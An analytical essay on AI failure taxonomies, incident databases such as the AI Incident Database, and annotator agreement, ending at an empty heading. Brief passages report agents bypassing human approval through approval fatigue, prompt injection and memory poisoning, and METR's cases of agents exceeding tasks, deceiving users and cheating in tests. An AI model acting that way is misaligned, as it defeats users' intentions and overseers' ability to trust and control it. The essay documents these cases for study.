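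Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta released in 2024 for other developers, uses a public taxonomy of 14 categories. Thirteen follow an MLCommons list of hazards, and Meta added one for the abuse of tools that run code. Developers can treat the output as a score and set their own thresholds. Meta warns in the model card that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge. A classifier that sees only a conversation cannot check whether a damaging claim about someone is true. In practice, its "defamation" category covers statements that resemble the ones labellers marked as defamatory, which differs from the legal meaning of the term.

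MLCommons turns its own test results into grades. A system earns "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating replies as a reference system. Buyers can use the grades to compare products, but an unchanged product could lose its grade if MLCommons chose a safer reference.

Some newer classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), take the written policy as an input along with the text to judge. A policy team can therefore change a definition and see the effect the same day, without new labels or training. The policy's wording can still be vague, however, and the model now classifies the unclear cases that labellers used to argue about.

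### Air Canada under four taxonomies

The airline chatbot's wrong answer about refunds is hard to classify with these lists. MAST does not apply because it covers teams of agents. The table shows the closest label in each of the other lists.

| Taxonomy | Closest label | Could an engineer act on it? | Could a regulator act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues (Microsoft) | Hallucinations, with "incorrect decision-making" as the effect | Partly. The answer was false, but the label gives no source for the error | Partly. The effect covers a customer's bad decision, but not the size of the loss |
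| MITRE, ATLAS | None, because nobody attacked the chatbot | No | No |
| NIST, AI 600-1 | Confabulation, and perhaps "human-AI configuration" | Partly. The suggested actions include checking the sources of a system's output | Partly. An official could ask how the airline had managed a known risk |
| MLCommons, AILuminate | Probably none; "specialized advice" is nearest | No | No |

Even the two labels that seem to fit the chatbot don't fit it easily. Bryan and colleagues define hallucinations as responses with incorrect information that the agent presents as fact. Read literally, this covers the chatbot's answer whether a language model composed it or a script supplied it. But their taxonomy is for agents and leaves out ordinary model failures unless agents add something new to them, and a chatbot that only answers questions is hardly an agent.

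The choice between two NIST labels affects who seems to be at fault in Moffatt. "Confabulation" means confidently stated but false content from generative AI, so it would not cover a scripted answer. "Human-AI configuration" includes users' over-reliance on a system, so applying it would suggest that the customer trusted the chatbot too much, whereas the tribunal found the reliance reasonable.

ATLAS lists financial harm, but only as the result of an attack. AILuminate's "specialized advice" category covers health, law, finance and elections, and a fare rule is arguably none of these. An evaluator who saw only the chatbot's reply would have no reason to doubt it, because finding the error requires comparing the reply with the bereavement page.

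None of the four taxonomies has a category such as "answer contradicts the page it links to", which an engineer could have acted on, or "misleading statement that cost a customer money", which a consumer regulator could have acted on. Such failures are outside ATLAS's scope, but a company that relied on ATLAS and AILuminate alone would have no category for the failure that led to the tribunal case against Air Canada.

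### How people make crosswalks, and where matching fails

A company that works with several taxonomies may want a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. To make one, somebody compares the definition and examples of each category in the first taxonomy with those in the second and records how the categories relate. NIST's method for comparing cybersecurity documents allows five answers: the two items are equal, the first contains the second, the second contains the first, they overlap, or they are unrelated. A careful crosswalk also gives the version of each taxonomy and the reason for each match, so that someone else can check it.

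Some categories are easy to match across taxonomies. Microsoft's "cross-domain prompt injection" is what others call indirect prompt injection, in which an agent treats text from an outside source as an instruction. Bryan and colleagues say the two terms are interchangeable. In Carlile's terms, this is a syntactic boundary, and a glossary is enough to cross it.

Other matches depend on the date of the comparison. In September 2025 MITRE added a technique for corrupting an agent's memory, which matches Microsoft's "memory poisoning", and another for corrupting a single conversation. The second had no obvious match in Microsoft's list until June 2026, when Microsoft added "session context contamination", so a crosswalk from early 2026 would show a gap there.

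Broad categories also match more easily than narrow ones. ATLAS and ATT&CK share 14 tactics because MITRE copied them from one to the other. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) tried to connect 333 ATT&CK techniques to ATLAS and found that MITRE publishes explicit cross-references for only 33 of them. It matched the rest by tactic and described these matches as its own inferences. Such a match shows only that two techniques serve the same purpose for an attacker. The techniques may have different causes and need different repairs, so an engineer learns little from the match.

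One category in a taxonomy may also correspond to several in another. *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) proposes 22 failure patterns from a user's point of view and compares them with the NIST and Microsoft lists. NIST's "confabulation" and Microsoft's "hallucinations" each cover six of Beyer's patterns. In one, the model fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible, and more source material may help. In another, the model brings in associations from its training that don't apply, and Beyer argues that more material makes this worse. If Beyer is right, an engineer can't tell from a report of "hallucination" which repair to try, and the wrong one could add to the errors.

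Beyer's evidence is thin. The patterns come from one person's legal research over more than 660 hours, mostly with one AI model, which also helped write the paper. Whether the six patterns are distinct is an open question. Two institutions independently merged the same six, which Beyer takes as a sign of a structural gap. A simpler explanation is that "hallucination" was already the common word, and NIST gives it as a synonym for its own term. One would also expect a boundary object to be a broad shared category, provided that each team then divides it further for its own work. Beyer's complaint is really that nobody has divided it for ordinary users.

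Lists are hardest to match when they classify different kinds of things. ATLAS classifies what an attacker does, and NIST classifies what might go wrong as a result. A prompt injection could expose personal data, produce dangerous content or have no effect, so its row in the crosswalk would need several of NIST's risks. In such cases, it makes more sense to label each incident from both lists than to match the lists with each other.

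A taxonomy may also need to be connected to evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) tried to turn ATLAS into an assessment that different auditors could repeat with the same result. MITRE links attack techniques to mitigations, but the mitigations are too general to check directly, so Huang and colleagues wrote their own table linking each one to specific controls. An assessor inspects evidence such as dependency lists and scan reports and scores each control from 0 to 3. A program then rates the feasibility of each attack technique, also from 0 to 3.

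They proved that the program behaves consistently. For example, strengthening a control never makes an attack more feasible. The proof does not cover the table of mitigations and controls, which rests on human judgement. They also tried the method on five open-source projects, recalculating the ratings as if a chosen set of controls had the top score. In one project, the number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from two to nine. The ratings of the worst risks did not change, because those risks depended on controls outside the set.

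### How far the documents meet the four tests

Microsoft's red team gives some evidence that taxonomies are in everyday use in its 2025 paper on testing 100 generative AI products. The team describes each finding by the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness and the impact, and maps the techniques to ATT&CK and ATLAS whenever it can. The actor may be an ordinary user with no hostile intent, so these terms could also describe Moffatt. The team classifies impacts as security or safety, and defines the safety categories with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules on AI. It finds safety harms harder to measure than security flaws, partly because the same prompt may not produce the same harm twice and partly because people disagree about what is harmful.

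There is some evidence that each group uses a taxonomy in its own work, but it mainly concerns engineers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), which is part of MITRE, used ATLAS to analyse security incidents involving OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. MITRE also makes ATLAS, so this use is to be expected. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a consultancy's assessment, warns that without a shared vocabulary teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. CyberDefenders recommends ATLAS as a common vocabulary for risk, audit and engineering teams. Both sources give reasons to adopt ATLAS, but neither shows that any policy officer has used it to write a rule. Similarly, Microsoft's mention of governance staff shows only that Microsoft hoped they would read its paper.

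The documents better fit the criterion that a taxonomy be loose in common use and detailed in local use. Huang and colleagues started from MITRE's general mitigations and made them exact enough to score. Meta took the MLCommons hazards, added one of its own and let developers choose their thresholds. Both local versions are much stricter than the shared ones, which remained available to everyone else.

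Evidence of movement back and forth comes mostly from Microsoft's revision. Version 1.0 was largely a forecast. A year of tests then confirmed some of its predictions, refuted others and led to seven new categories, although the announcement does not say which predictions were refuted. The red team both ran the tests and revised the list, so this movement took place within one engineering team. The Office of Responsible AI helped to vet version 1.0, but Microsoft gives no example of a test leading to a change in a rule, or the reverse. Red teamers most consistently exploited ways to bypass human approval, for example when people tire of requests and approve them without looking. This finding could easily have led to a rule change, because any policy that relies on a person to approve an agent's actions would need to account for it.

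Published taxonomies are least informative about whether teams cooperate before they agree on meanings. They give one definition for each category, so readers could not tell if the Office of Responsible AI and the red team had argued over "excessive agency". A long list of contributors may even be evidence against such cooperation, since it suggests that people agreed on a wording before they published. Crosswalks are more promising evidence, because there is little reason to make one unless groups have kept their own terms and still need to compare results. But the crosswalks by Beyer and in the healthcare study come from outside researchers, and neither shows that a policy team and an engineering team have used one to reach a decision together.

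## Incident databases and the rules their editors follow

Incident databases show more about arguments over hard cases than published taxonomies do, because their editors have to agree on how to sort real events. The AI Incident Database is especially useful because its editors publish their rules.

### From a news story to a record

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors encourage submissions even when the submitter doubts that the event qualifies. The report is usually a news article, but it can be a court filing or a regulator's notice. The submitter supplies its link, author, date and full text.

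An editor then checks whether the database already covers the event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a report, which is a piece of evidence, from an incident, which is the editors' own short account of what happened. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editor files the regulator's notice under the existing incident. For the same reason, all six articles about Air Canada's chatbot share one incident number.

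If the event is new, the editor asks five questions. Did something specific happen? Was an AI system involved, even if nobody can name the exact model? Would the harm probably have occurred in much the same way without it? Was there harm or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience? Does at least one source support the essential facts? Editors use the third question to exclude many stories that merely mention AI. For example, if a company collects its employees' data to train a model and the data leaks through an ordinary access-control fault, the leak is out of scope.

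A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because its safeguard worked. An engineer would probably want to read about both, and might learn more from the second.

By default, the editors also exclude errors that never leave testing and wrong answers that nobody relied on. The Air Canada case easily meets the criterion for harm but may not meet the one for AI.

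Once an event qualifies, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and names the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to use words such as "allegedly" for unproven claims, but to state a violation directly once a court has found one. They also ask editors to list products in the field for systems, not in the fields for the people or companies responsible. The Air Canada entry uses "allegedly" and lists the chatbot as a deployer, so it follows neither rule, but it is older than this version of the guide.

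Classification under a taxonomy is the last step, and many records never reach it. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports that people had reviewed and that both people and software were classifying, according to McGregor (2026) in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*.

### Issues and variants

The founders chose the word "incident" after rejecting several others. McGregor explains that "accident" and "failure" leave out intentional harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" do not describe events, and "crash" and "recall" are too specific. But the editors soon had many reports that didn't fit, because they had decided to collect only events.

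*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of reports that did not qualify as incidents. Two years after its launch, the database had more than 300 incidents. An article about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could bring charges was left out because nobody had yet reported a harm. A warning about deepfakes in online relationships did not qualify because it gave no specific example. The backlog also included research showing that small changes to a stop sign could fool image-recognition software, but nobody had used the trick on a road.

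The hardest case concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors had at least nine reports about it but knew of no misidentification, so they had no event to record. They could have treated the system's existence as a violation of Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But some Palestinians might reply that the guards would impose similar harms without the software, and the incident would then fail the test of causation.

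The editors added a looser category, "issue", for harms that have not yet occurred or come to light. Computer security similarly distinguishes a known weakness from an actual exposure of data, and American aviation rules distinguish accidents, which operators must always report, from incidents, which they usually need not. McGregor and colleagues add that if governments begin to punish companies for hiding incidents, the "issue" category would let a company disclose a problem before settling how to classify it.

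In Star's terms, the backlog was a residual category. The editors improved it by naming it and making it searchable, but the new category is still very mixed. The prosecutor, the dating advice and the altered stop sign have little in common except that none has a known victim. An engineer could write a test based on the stop sign but could do nothing with the dating advice.

If the checkpoint software misidentified a thousand people, a thousand separate records would overwhelm the editors. They therefore introduced the "variant", a new event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. The proposed identifier has separate parts for the database, the incident and the variant, so that national databases could refer to each other's records.

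Variants could also be useful to engineers. In a post announcing the change, McGregor and colleagues said they hoped to collect large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use as safety tests. The 2026 guide makes collecting them harder in practice. Editors should normally link two incidents as related, not as variants, if the system is unknown or the mechanism differs. Press reports often omit the mechanism.

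The 2022 changes show that cases can alter a shared category, which is the kind of back-and-forth movement Star considered essential to a boundary object. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as "adaptive", with a growing set of rules instead of a fixed definition. But the movement was between editors and the people who sent them reports, so it doesn't show that a policy team and an engineering team adjusted the category together.

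### Harms and causes in the same records

The database's two main taxonomies are CSET's, which sorts harms, and Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which sorts causes. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, developed CSET's framework partly by annotating about 100 incidents. They separate tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm. Their example of intangible harm is a child who sees a violent video. The child may visibly cry, but the harm could occur even if the child doesn't.

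An annotator also has to decide whether the harm definitely happened, nearly happened or could have happened. Harms that fit none of the suggested categories go under "Other", and organisations can add their own categories. The framework is meant to be a common core that each user makes more exact, and users should document their changes so that others can compare the results. This is very close to Star and Griesemer's description of an object that is loose in common use and detailed in local use.

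GMF's annotators have a harder task, because news reports seldom give technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, propose working from what is known to what is not. The annotator first records the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the news report. Next, the annotator looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, and uses these and expert knowledge to infer how the system was probably built. Finally, the annotator infers what went wrong, again using similar incidents. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential" and includes the passage that supports it.

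The table shows how an annotator might apply both taxonomies to three records. The second record is Incident 72, in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and the police arrested him.

| Record | CSET: what was the harm? | GMF: what was the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits, where a tax authority's software helped to accuse thousands of families of fraud | Debt (tangible) and worse treatment of immigrant families (intangible) | The goal was to predict fraud. The method and fault may differ between versions of the software |
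| Facebook's mistranslation | Probably a violation of civil rights (intangible) | The goal was translation. The annotator has to infer the method and fault from similar systems |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Financial loss (tangible) | The goal was to answer customers. The method could be "conditional logic" if it used a script or "transformer" if it used a language model |

The causes in the last column are less certain than the harms. In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor classified, just over half of the labels were marked only as "potential". The average incident had 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 causes, so the annotators assigned the most labels where they had the least direct evidence. Some failures have several causes, but some of these labels may be alternative guesses.

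Annotators also consult earlier labels when they classify a new incident, so one mistaken inference could influence the next. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" technical failure as one that "almost certainly" contributed, so even these labels are not certain. The most common known failure, in 68 incidents, is "generalization failure", which roughly means that a system performed badly in situations unlike those in its training data. An engineer who knows this about a product still has to find out which situations caused the problem.

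### Dates, numbers and severity

An editor may also have to leave the dates and number of incidents in the Dutch case unsettled. Paeth and colleagues, who reviewed more than 750 incidents, point out that nobody outside knows exactly when the discriminatory parts of the software came into use. When the harm ended is equally unclear, because the authorities took many children into foster care. An editor can treat the affair as one incident or each family's experience as a separate one.

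The database has separate entries for accidents involving the same Tesla models and systems, but reports often lack the technical details needed to tell one crash from another. One entry covers an American investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Incident counts are even less certain for chatbots, because a small rate of false answers can affect thousands of people, most of whom will never report it.

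Some incidents have no identifiable victim. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues count such cases as harm to society, but concede that they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. Intangible harms pose a similar problem, because annotators often cannot tell whether distress occurred or was only likely.

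Severity is largely missing. Hoffmann and Frase left it for a later version of their framework, along with how widely a harm spreads. The editors' threshold for inclusion is low, so a corrected court filing and a fatal crash can each count as one incident. The 2026 guide also allows separate records for a disinformation campaign and for a single deepfake within it. This makes both easier to find, but the total then depends partly on how editors divide events. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to use incident counts as safety rates.

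Paeth and colleagues think incident collection should continue despite uncertainty, since aviation and cybersecurity reporting also work with incomplete facts. They recommend recording the uncertainty openly, as GMF does with its "known" and "potential" labels. The database's basic records have no such labels and instead use words like "reportedly", which a reader understands but a program counting incidents will ignore.

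### One schema or several taxonomies

The AI Incident Database's editors accept that different users need different categories. The database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out seven principles for admitting new taxonomies. A taxonomy should not substantially duplicate an existing one, its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, and it should describe incidents without blaming anyone. The editors prefer organisations that will keep classifying new incidents. Each taxonomy should also "ideally" be mappable to the others.

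The best argument for this arrangement is that groups don't have to agree on one set of labels. A child-protection authority and a security engineer can each add their own to the same numbered incident. McGregor argues more broadly for many databases that share their data. AI can be involved in almost any kind of harm, and dozens of organisations already collect reports on security, consumer products or online safety. They are unlikely to abandon their own categories for a new list.

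Agarwal and Nene, who work at Indian government institutes for telecommunications and defence technology, think AI incident databases vary too much. Their paper, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), proposes 30 standard fields, four of which describe the person submitting the report and would stay private. It compares the other 26 with the fields in the AI Incident Database and the public AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. Only five appear in both: the identifier, title, date, deployer and developer. Six appear in neither, including severity, cause and software version.

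This is a serious problem in practice, because a regulator counting the AI failures that had interrupted electricity supplies would have to reread the original articles. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Incident Database, since it covers only the basic fields and leaves out GMF, which does record causes. But by 2024 annotators had applied GMF to only about a quarter of the incidents. That tends to support the complaint, because a category is of little use for counting if most records lack it.

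AIAAIC takes a third position. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing taxonomies mostly serve practitioners and governments and neglect the wider public. Its own taxonomy has nine types of harm and 69 subcategories, ranging from loss of autonomy to environmental damage. More than 25 volunteers developed it "outside-in" from reports of actual harm. They made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and revised the definitions where they disagreed.

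The strongest argument for this approach comes from records that Agarwal and Nene want to exclude. One concerns smog from gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI. Agarwal and Nene say this is not an AI incident because no AI application produced the smog. That makes sense to someone looking for faulty software, but a person living near the turbines has still suffered from the AI industry and might reasonably expect a public record of AI's harms to include the smog. A separate taxonomy can keep this record, which a compulsory definition would exclude.

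The volunteers had not tested their categories on people outside their own group, which is a significant weakness in a taxonomy for the public. In 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that only AIAAIC's premium members could see its data on harms, which hindered public use. Because the taxonomy excludes technology and causes by design, it gives engineers little help with repairs.

A schema specifies which fields a record must have, while a taxonomy specifies the categories that can go in them. Databases can therefore share a schema and use different taxonomies, which makes the dispute narrower than it first appears. Agarwal and Nene want one schema, but they also propose a separate taxonomy for telecommunications and energy, where general categories miss important details. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* combines a standard classification with a federated system of reports.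 A short set of common fields and several taxonomies would probably serve most users better than either a single list or no common structure. The main difficulty is the ongoing work of filling in each additional field.

### Automated news and laboratory records

The OECD's monitor reduces that labour by automating it. Software from a commercial service, Event Registry, follows news around the world, groups articles into incidents and classifies the harms (Ledford, 2025, *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*). Each incident's headline and summary come from the article on the most visited website. The monitor can cover far more news than human editors could, but popular websites are not necessarily accurate.

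METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, worked with the four companies on the study. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. In 25 cases the agent did both. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

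| Collection | Main evidence | Who sorts it | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports, mostly news | Editors, with some machine classification | Harm or near harm that involves AI |
| AIAAIC | News, research and legal reports | Contributors to the repository | Harms and controversies around AI, algorithms and automation |
| OECD monitor | News | Software | Harm, or a future threat of it |
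| METR | Its own tests and companies' disclosures | METR's staff and an AI grader | An agent clearly acting against its user's intention |

METR uses "incident" differently, since a case need not have harmed anyone. Eighteen of its cases come from its own evaluations, and the AI Incident Database's editors would exclude these by default. They would be valuable to an engineer trying to stop agents from cheating, especially where METR has published the full transcript, but much less useful to a consumer regulator.

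Laboratory records have their own selection problem. METR took 21 cases from documents that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared only two privately, and METR does not name them. Anthropic may account for so many cases mainly because it publishes more detail. METR also chose the most interesting examples from more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests, and it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

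### What news reports hide from engineers

A journalist normally reports who suffered and which company was responsible. An engineer who wants to reproduce the failure also needs the exact input, software version, settings and logs. Knowing how often the system handled similar cases correctly would help too, but that is rarely newsworthy. A product can also change a great deal while keeping its name, so Atherton and McGregor warn against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically the same in 2026.

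News coverage affects which failures appear in incident databases. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, well-known companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations to be underrepresented. News reports can also be wrong about causes. When Amazon's experimental hiring software marked down women, some articles blamed sexist data and others misdescribed how such software works, according to Ledford. An annotator who read only one of these articles could easily record the wrong fault.

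Companies could supply better information, but an engineer's frank account of a defect could help a customer win a lawsuit. McGregor observes that companies need accident records to improve their products, and that the same records matter for product liability. Sharing information about attacks is commercially easier because companies already cooperate on security. This may partly explain why shared engineering taxonomies describe attackers in detail but barely cover failures such as a wrong answer about refunds.

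### Using the records for policy and for repairs

Policymakers can also struggle to find what they need. Ledford searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for harms to workers in the United States. The monitor's category for workers returned 600 incidents from January 2023 to August 2024, but it covers both people whose jobs AI replaces and people who build AI. The monitor marked 35 per cent of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25 per cent of all incidents, and they were concentrated in arts and entertainment. Heavy coverage of the Hollywood strikes may have contributed to that.

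The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched the full text of 3,545 reports for words such as "hiring" and "workplace". After reading the results, Ledford judged that 57 of the 721 incidents concerned labour. All the incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but they made up only six of the 57. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, of which only 11 were relevant, since the word also appears in stories about consumer settlements.

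This is good evidence that the categories did not suit one important policy question, but weaker evidence about policymaking in general, because Ledford did not observe any officials using the databases and another researcher might define "labour" differently. Still, an official with less time than Ledford would probably have found less.

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) tried to make incident records more useful for prevention by connecting failures to the responses that followed. They combined 9,705 news articles from the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the actions people took, which it found in about 6,900 articles. They then extended a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) taxonomy of 831 recommended measures from 13 published frameworks.

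News reports described responses that the frameworks had omitted. The new categories include withdrawing a product or feature, legal action, financial remedies, and "Avoidance & Denial", in which a company rejects responsibility. About 40 per cent of the labels belonged to new subcategories. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67 per cent increase in the taxonomy's coverage, but that figure is the number of labels in new subcategories divided by the number in old ones. The number of subcategories rose from 23 to 32.

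A policy team can learn from the results what companies and governments tend to do after a failure, but not what works. The researchers did not measure whether a response prevented the next failure, and some responses, such as denial, do not fix anything. The same model extracted and classified the responses, though the researchers checked 300 of the classifications by hand.

In the Air Canada case, Popchanovska and colleagues report that the airline suspended its chatbot. A regulator can count this as a corrective action, but an engineer building a replacement would still not know what had gone wrong in the old one.

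## Do different people classify the same failure alike?

Every label in an incident database is a judgement, and another person might have labelled the same incident differently. Researchers check for this by having several people classify the same cases separately and comparing their labels. How closely the labels match is called inter-annotator agreement.

### What kappa measures

The percentage of matching labels overstates agreement, because even people who guess will sometimes choose the same label. Suppose two annotators read 100 incidents and mark each as "harm occurred" or "no harm". They agree on 80, marking 60 as harm and 20 as no harm. They disagree on the other 20, and each marks 10 of those as harm, so each has marked 70 incidents as harm. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have chosen "harm" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "no harm" in 0.3 × 0.3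 = 9%. They would have agreed on about 58% of the incidents by chance.

Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

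Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If each annotator had marked 90 incidents as harm and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.82 and kappa about −0.11. If each had marked 50, kappa would have been 0.60. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappas from different studies can't be compared reliably, so small differences between the figures below mean little.

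Weighted kappa suits ordered scales such as severity, because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can be used with more than two annotators.

### Tests on AI failures

The AI Incident Database publishes each annotator's CSET harm labels separately. Annotators using its form, AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, are supposed to answer "maybe" if they can't tell whether a system is AI or follows fixed rules, which is probably the right answer for Air Canada's chatbot. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and extra questions reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. They don't give a kappa, but anyone could calculate one from separately published labels.

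*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much-quoted kappa of 0.88 for MAST, its taxonomy of failures in teams of AI agents. Three annotators labelled 15 records and revised the definitions between rounds, so the figure measures agreement among people who had already argued about what the categories meant. A language model that applied the finished taxonomy scored 0.77, and agreement was 0.79 on systems that weren't used to build it. These are good results for a taxonomy with 14 categories.

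People outside the project have found MAST a little harder to use. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied it to three failures by teams of agents that were estimating probabilities. Two fitted clearly, but no single category matched the third, in which the agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates. Experts can also disagree about similar material. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether teams of agents had properly grounded what they told each other or had, for example, assumed facts without checking. The experts' Fleiss' kappa for agreement was only 0.398.

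Engineers with a common rulebook agree more. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 failures in services that run AI models for customers. Two raters tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of them, discussed their disagreements and refined the rules. Five engineers then assigned each failure to one of four root causes, such as infrastructure failure. When the researchers had 31 of the failures labelled again, kappa was 0.89, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. The engineers were sorting failures of a kind they knew well, and presumably had better technical information than a newspaper article provides.

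People classifying failures from public reports seem to agree less on causes than on harms. Two coders for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* independently labelled 150 of its 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable for types of harm but only moderate for failure modes. This fits the experience of editors at the AI Incident Database, who often have to infer a cause that no journalist reported.

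Perfect agreement within one profession can also hide disagreement between professions. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts failures of language models into six classes. Its author and an engineer at Meta separately labelled 20 incidents and agreed on all of them, which the paper treats as strong evidence that the classes are unambiguous. But the engineer flagged several borderline cases, including two in which a model had invented legal advice or citations. Each of these two fits both the class for its mechanism, hallucination, and the class for its consequence, legal liability. Two people who work on AI evaluation may choose the same class without much thought, but a company lawyer could easily choose the other, and the test included no lawyers.

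### The MIT incident tracker

Human annotators have labelled only a fraction of the incidents on record, so researchers increasingly use language models to classify them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker has classified about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A model rates each incident for 13 kinds of harm, ten of them from CSET's taxonomy, on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

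*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described an early version of a classifier that rated severity in a separate step, using only a structured list of the reported harms, because commentary in the original articles had skewed the model's ratings. Spot checks suggested that the severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents. The differences were more common in qualitative categories than in those where harm could be counted.

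The tracker's makers now say that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* promises an article on this. The available evidence is a pilot study reported in MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified ten incidents from the raw reports, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for each rating. The study compared those labels with the ones eight language models produced.

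The claim is fair, but two experts are a low standard to compare against. Before their discussion, the reviewers' weighted kappa was 0.56 for an incident's risk level under the EU's AI Act and only 0.31 for severity of harm. The severity figure may exaggerate their disagreement. It covers ten kinds of harm for each incident, but few incidents cause more than two or three, so most ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale. A few disagreements can then lower kappa a great deal, as in the example with 90 harmful incidents. Even so, a policymaker who sees an incident rated "severe" should know that a second expert might well have rated it differently.

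The models had the most trouble with the AI Act. Four of the eight scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the explanations for the ratings and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on every taxonomy. However, the team refined and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, and it plans a larger study with incidents held back for testing. The pilot also covered only the original ten kinds of harm. The three newer ones include psychological harm, which is probably among the hardest to rate from a news report.

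A related study had more raters but narrower questions. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people and a model judge whether incidents belonged in either of two counts. One count covered injuries and damage involving autonomous vehicles and had three human raters. The other covered chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and had four.

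| Average kappa | Vehicles, between people | Vehicles, model and people | Chatbots, between people | Chatbots, model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it the specified kind of system or conversation? | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Did the specified harm occur? | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Does the incident belong in the count? | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On both topics, people agreed more about the harm than about whether the incident involved the right kind of system or conversation. Agreement on the final decision was higher between the model and people than among people, but Mengesha and colleagues advise against giving this result much weight because they ran only one model, once, and the only rater it matched perfectly may have seen its labels. They recommend at least five raters per topic, a second model and a second run.

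Models also do well on fairly concrete questions. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model agreed with the researchers' consensus on which work tasks an incident involved, with a kappa of 0.76. The style of the record also matters. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security weakness. The 342 incidents from the AIAAIC repository read like journalism, and according to the study, its counts for the harms they describe rest on weaker measurement than its counts for security flaws. A taxonomy written for engineers may therefore work less well on the journalistic records that policy staff are most likely to have.

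### What software security learned from severity scores

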